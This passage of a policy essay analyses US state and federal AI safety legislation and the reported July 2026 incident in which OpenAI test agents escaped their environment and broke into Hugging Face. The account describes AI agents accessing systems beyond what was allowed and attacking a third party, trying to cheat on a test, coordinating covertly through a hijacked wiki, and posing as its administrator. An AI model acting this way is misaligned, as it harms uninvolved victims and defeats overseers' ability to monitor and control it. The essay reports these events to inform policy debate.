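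Companies had more success with the details. On 5 September 2025, eight days before the final vote, amendments to SB 53 cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the protections for contractors who reported dangers. Companies' assessments of the models they use internally would go to the state in confidence instead of being published. The Assembly committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

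California's first chatbot law also became weaker before it passed, but Common Sense Media could respond with a ballot measure. No one could credibly threaten a ballot measure over audits of frontier models in 2025. Audit requirements did return in Illinois the next year, so lawmaking that draws little public attention can also produce stronger rules. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported those requirements, and it isn't clear they would have survived if both had objected.

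Few voters were following these bills, though most Americans tell pollsters that they want independent safety standards. Such support can reassure a legislator that voting for a frontier bill is politically safe. But it gives her little reason to fight for a particular clause, because these supporters won't know if she gives it up.

### Whether popular harms protected the frontier laws

A law with few committed supporters is also easier for a higher level of government to override. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They later shortened the ban to five years and limited it to states that wanted certain federal broadband grants. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

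Many opponents of the moratorium worried about overriding states on issues such as child safety and copyright, according to *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025). At the time, SB 53 was still in the California legislature and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. The moratorium did not distinguish these frontier bills from a law on chatbots for children, so senators who opposed it to protect children also protected the frontier bills.

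Child safety was only part of the reason the moratorium failed. Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington, and some senators may have cited children because that argument was hard to oppose. The opposition was also weaker than the vote suggests, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. But without the popular laws, its backers could much more easily have presented it as a defence of innovation against state bureaucrats.

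They tried again in November, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling several federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding federal money from the states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order let states keep their own rules on child safety and data centres. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, stressed that the administration would leave child safety laws alone, but it made no such promise about frontier AI rules.

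This removed most of the accidental protection for frontier laws. The moratorium had treated all state AI laws alike, so a senator in July could defend every one of them by talking about children. An opponent could end that protection by exempting the popular laws, and a governor who wanted to keep a frontier law in December had to defend that law itself.

Even so, the order had not overturned any of the three frontier laws by the summer of 2026. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump signed his order. Illinois went further the next year. Zhang and colleagues point out that such laws generally stay in force unless Congress passes a law overriding them. The order may have done more to discourage new laws than to remove old ones. Brennen found that fewer states had passed AI laws by July 2026 than a year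 earlier, though about the same share of Republican and Democratic states had done so. Legislators may also have neglected frontier models because nobody in their districts was asking about them.

Combining frontier rules and child protection in one bill has not worked as well, and Illinois legislators passed the version without child protection. Adding rules on chatbots for children would have attracted more supporters, but it would also have created new disputes with companies that had already agreed to the rest.

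### Who should set the priorities

One could object that a few companies, advocacy groups and professors should not decide which dangers a state prepares for, because how much risk to accept, and in exchange for what, is partly a question of values. A researcher may know better than a bus driver how likely a model is to escape its developer's control. But she has no special authority on whether getting a new cancer drug five years sooner would be worth a 1% chance of such an escape, and the bus driver would bear the consequences too.

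Experts also disagree, so whoever chooses them has a lot of influence over the advice. A random panel of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed might have told Newsom to start with disinformation or scams. California's working group included serious scholars, but voters had no say in who joined it or what it was asked to study.

The best argument on the other side is that public attention tends to come after people have been harmed, which is a serious problem when the first major case might kill thousands. The delay matters less for deepfakes, because a law passed after the first few hundred cases can still protect most of the people who would otherwise become victims. The Assembly committee quotes the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts helped write, on this "evidence dilemma". Acting early may produce rules that turn out to be useless, while waiting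 for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

Voters also can't demand action on a danger they can't see. The companies that make deceptive models hold most of the evidence about them, as tobacco companies once did with smoking. An expert who gets that evidence published isn't taking a decision away from the public. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. On this view, experts can reasonably decide what companies must disclose, and leave voters and their representatives to decide how much risk is acceptable.

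I find that division of labour persuasive in principle, but the laws follow it only halfway.

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed report could show hackers where a model is weak. But the public will get only yearly summaries that leave out companies' names, the first due in California in January 2027. Officials will learn much more from these laws than voters will, and summaries without names are unlikely to start a public argument that would let voters set priorities themselves.

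The remaining worry is that SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework instead of setting a standard. The state can fine a developer for breaking the promises in its framework. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that fails a certain test, and another promises only to review the results. If both release a model that fails, only the first has broken the law. Companies must publish their frameworks, justify any material change within 30 days and avoid misleading statements, so a vague promise may embarrass them. The Illinois audits won't solve this, because a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

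Developers' influence could have gone further. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A family harmed by a model could have lost its claim because the developer had published those documents on its website.

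Most of the duties in these laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the laws fit less well with the common suspicion that large developers want regulation in order to burden small rivals. California's business groups made the opposite complaint, that the bill ignored small companies able to build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Large developers more likely benefit because the rules resemble what they already do.

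Legislators will find it hard to avoid some dependence on developers, because few people outside these companies know how to test a frontier model. But they can still require more than existing practice. In June 2025, New York's legislators voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Negotiators removed the ban over the following months, and too few voters were following the issue for anyone to lose an election over it.

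## What changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that its staff had contained the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test.

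Unlike earlier laboratory results, the breach looked like a focusing event because it was sudden, made headlines around the world and harmed a company that had no part in the test. If the theory of focusing events is right, loss of control should have moved up the policy agenda afterwards, and people who already cared about it should have used the breach to press for action, though they would not necessarily have got a law passed.

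### What came out later

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, shows that the company had missed early signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

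*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the attack. This was a temporary loss of control, because the agents were acting against OpenAI's intentions and the company couldn't promptly stop an attack it didn't know about.

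The attack was also bigger than outsiders had assumed. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator who had expected that a few agents had escaped. Instead, 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had worked together against Hugging Face. Most already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found those answers. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

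Anthropic later reported four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and that some had posed as its administrator. Techdirt writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months.

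These disclosures gave journalists a run of loss-of-control incidents to report, much as they had with deepfakes.

### The argument over "rogue"

News outlets wrote in many headlines that the agents had "gone rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed that description to OpenAI, but the company's 21 July statement did not use the word "rogue".

Critics thought the word understated OpenAI's responsibility. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot’s rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a person gives it an objective. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, accused companies of turning their bad practices into marketing. Other ethicists noted that the same attack by a person would have been a crime.

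The critics are right to hold OpenAI responsible. It chose to test hacking with reduced safeguards, and it failed to act on what its staff had seen in May. The word "rogue" makes the breach sound like an accident, and in Deborah Stone's terms, people are less likely to treat an accident as the government's business.

But some of them go further and call it merely a case of poor security. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Techdirt rejects the word but still takes the danger seriously.

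The choice of word probably affects which remedy people favor more than how worried they are. A lawmaker who blames the agents will want a way to switch them off, while one who blames the company may prefer to let victims sue. Congress has received both kinds of proposal. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking.

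Hugging Face did not seem to want to blame anyone. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help and said the incident proved what the company had "long believed", that AI safety requires openness, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Another co-founder, Thomas Wolf, complained that defenders needed better access to powerful models. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because leading American ones refused to process the data, as Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports.

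The breach had an identifiable victim in Hugging Face. But unlike the parents of dead teenagers, the company did not campaign for tighter rules, so the pressure had to come from politicians, researchers and rival companies. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes some of that pressure in the first week, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was avoiding journalists' questions about the attack.

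### Worry stayed level while priority rose

The breach doesn't seem to have persuaded many more people that AI could escape human control. In an early October 2026 poll of 3,526 registered American voters, 62% said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Roughly the same share had said so in August 2025, almost a year before the breach. The October sample was big enough to detect a large change.

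Government Technology's *What Percentage of Americans Think AI Is Bad for Humanity?* gives a figure of 58% for August 2025, four points lower. That figure covers all adults, and registered voters were already more worried, so the difference doesn't establish that concern rose. The belief was also common before either poll. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), although that question was worded differently.

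People who already held this belief may have come to hold it more strongly, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't show. Opinion on other AI questions did move over the same period. The share who thought the government should not use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% to 57%.

The priority people gave AI changed much more. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 7% included AI in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue grew as much. In October, AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, which 61% chose.

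Gallup's question could easily miss such a rise, because it counts only the problem that people put first.

The timing suggests that the breach was not the only cause of the rise. The figure rose by four points in the eight months to August, then by five points in each of the next two months. If the breach had been the only cause, most of the increase should have appeared by August. In September, someone publicly resigned from Anthropic, the heads of several developers called for a slowdown, and an election campaign entered its last stretch. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about the slowdown, according to The Straits Times.

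The breach may still have mattered indirectly, because the people issuing those warnings could cite it as a recent example. But Navigator's question covers AI as a whole, so some of the rise could come from concern about jobs or electricity bills.

People also seem to have noticed the hacking more than the loss of control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than for any other danger the article lists. Job losses came next at 65%, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. There is no earlier figure to compare these with, but they match what framing research would predict, since many reports described the breach as a hack.

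### The bills that followed

Members of Congress responded quickly, partly because some had already done the drafting.

| Measure | First public version | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the government order them to | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | June, as part of a larger draft | Require independent assessments and incident reports | Under revision |
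| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Not enacted |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | Have a federal agency write guidelines on controlling agents | Not enacted |
| White House accord | 29 September | Commit six companies to four layers of checks | Signed, with no legal force |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cited the breach as a reason for it. But the posted copy of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that this was three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part.

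The FRONTIER Act also grew out of an earlier proposal, a 269-page draft that representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Mollenkamp describes the draft as their "long-expected framework". They introduced the shorter bill on 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act.

This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts. The breach produced neither idea, but it gave the sponsors of both bills a reason to call them urgent. On 6 August, Lieu argued that further hacks made it necessary to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

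The two proposals from September differ greatly in ambition. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways for organisations to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

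Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar's demands had grown since July. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, he had called for mandatory safety tests, mandatory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation.

Their bill shows how hard it is to define such a ban. Its summary describes superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that could dominate humans. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation, as OpenAI's agents had just done. Depending on how the criteria combine, the bill might cover existing models. Its supporters may want that, but it would make the bill much harder to pass.

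### A law that might have missed the breach

The AI Kill Switch Act covers both of the developers' less familiar worries. Anadolu Agency reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to limit a system or shut it down after certain events, including the system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, pursuing a goal its developer never intended, or hiding its abilities from those monitoring it. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

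But the bill might not have applied to the breach that its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) OpenAI's agents got out during a structured test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the model mainly responsible was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

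A lawyer for the government could argue that the test did not extend to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test's questions. The bill's wording gives some support to both arguments, and it would be better to settle which is right before an emergency.

Like the exception in California's law, the exclusion avoids punishing companies for testing thoroughly. That is a good reason to exclude what a model does inside a test, but a much weaker reason to exclude an attack on somebody else's computers. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays within the test environment would protect honest testing without exempting a breach like this one.

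Anthropic's four incidents also began in tests, as did Meta's, so the bill as written could miss many of the events that made it seem urgent. This gap may exist because the draft dates from before the public knew that a test could end this way.

The FRONTIER Act would come closer. It covers developers' internal use of their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to keep assessing their safety measures. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend work on the model.

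That bill has a different drawback for people who want strict rules, because as introduced it would stop states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. A federal response to the breach could therefore stop other states from going further than Illinois. The bill's sponsors promised a single national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In November, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

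### One objection and a lunch

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance his bill requiring an off switch for advanced models. This was the fastest route to a law, but a single objection could stop it, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

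Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable for a rule on AI in general, but weaker for the House bill, which applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year. Kennedy's request came in the last week before the House left Washington for the election, so there was little time to resolve the disagreement.

The White House preferred voluntary measures both before and after the breach. When Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to offer voluntary reviews of frontier models. In early August, his officials met the leading developers to clear up confusion about the government's approach. Little of this happened in public, as reflected in the title of Nolan's report on the meeting, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

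On 14 September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Fifteen days later, he signed a safety accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Under the accord, companies developing frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. They should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which seems to be a direct response to the summer's incidents.

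Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it has no legal weight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Several of the companies had already promised to use outside evaluators, so the accord may have changed little of what they do.

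The government's position changed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", but the accord endorsed them and said it might make sense to put its measures into law. Eastland connects the change to the approaching election as well as to the hacks. Trump would have had less reason to hold the lunch if he had expected voters to forget about AI.

### What voters decided in November

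The election on 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Polls differ on how much AI contributed to the result.

Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters can call many issues a major factor, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, reports that AI came last in several NBC exit polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote.

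These results are compatible, but they can't show whether voters feared losing control of AI, because the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one answer. Voters angry about their electricity bills and voters frightened by the Hugging Face breach would have given the same answer.

Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed having a data centre built in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. However, most Republicans also objected and still voted for Republican candidates, which suggests that the issue changed fewer votes than these majorities imply.

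Data centres were also the one part of the dispute that many people could vote on directly, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. These measures turned public opinion into rules without needing a legislature to act. Cato points out that 21 were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. This makes them poor evidence of a uniform national revolt.

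In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of illegal immigration or foreign competition. That was also higher than the figure for loss of control, and worry about jobs probably contributed to voters' dislike of AI. But none of these exit polls separated jobs from other concerns about AI, so there is no good way to tell how many votes the issue changed.

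Anger about data centres may still help people who worry about losing control of AI. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre in their area, though either opinion could have led to the other. A candidate can also connect the two issues, as William Lawrence did in Michigan when he built his House campaign around opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. He won, so one more member of Congress will support a pause, even if many of his voters were thinking about a nearby data centre.

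### The law in early December

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the bills that followed the breach. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into a final law or whether it should override state rules. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Congress, too, was moving faster on data centres. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centres cause, but the bill had not yet passed.

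The binding American rules aimed most directly at loss of control were therefore still the state laws on frontier models, which all predate the breach. California did pass two laws on auditing AI in the autumn. The breach may have helped them pass, but legislators there had been arguing about audits since 2024.

The breach partly supports focusing-event theory. Loss of control reached the formal agenda within days, and support has since become more organised. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate future incidents and brief Congress on them. A campaign group called Irreplaceable has started spending at least $1 million to demand a halt to frontier development.

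Five months is also a short time for Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which almost nobody opposed, took eleven months from introduction to signature. A fairer test will come in 2027, when Lieu joins the leadership that decides what the House works on. His bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January. Trump, who could veto it, still says the companies should police themselves.
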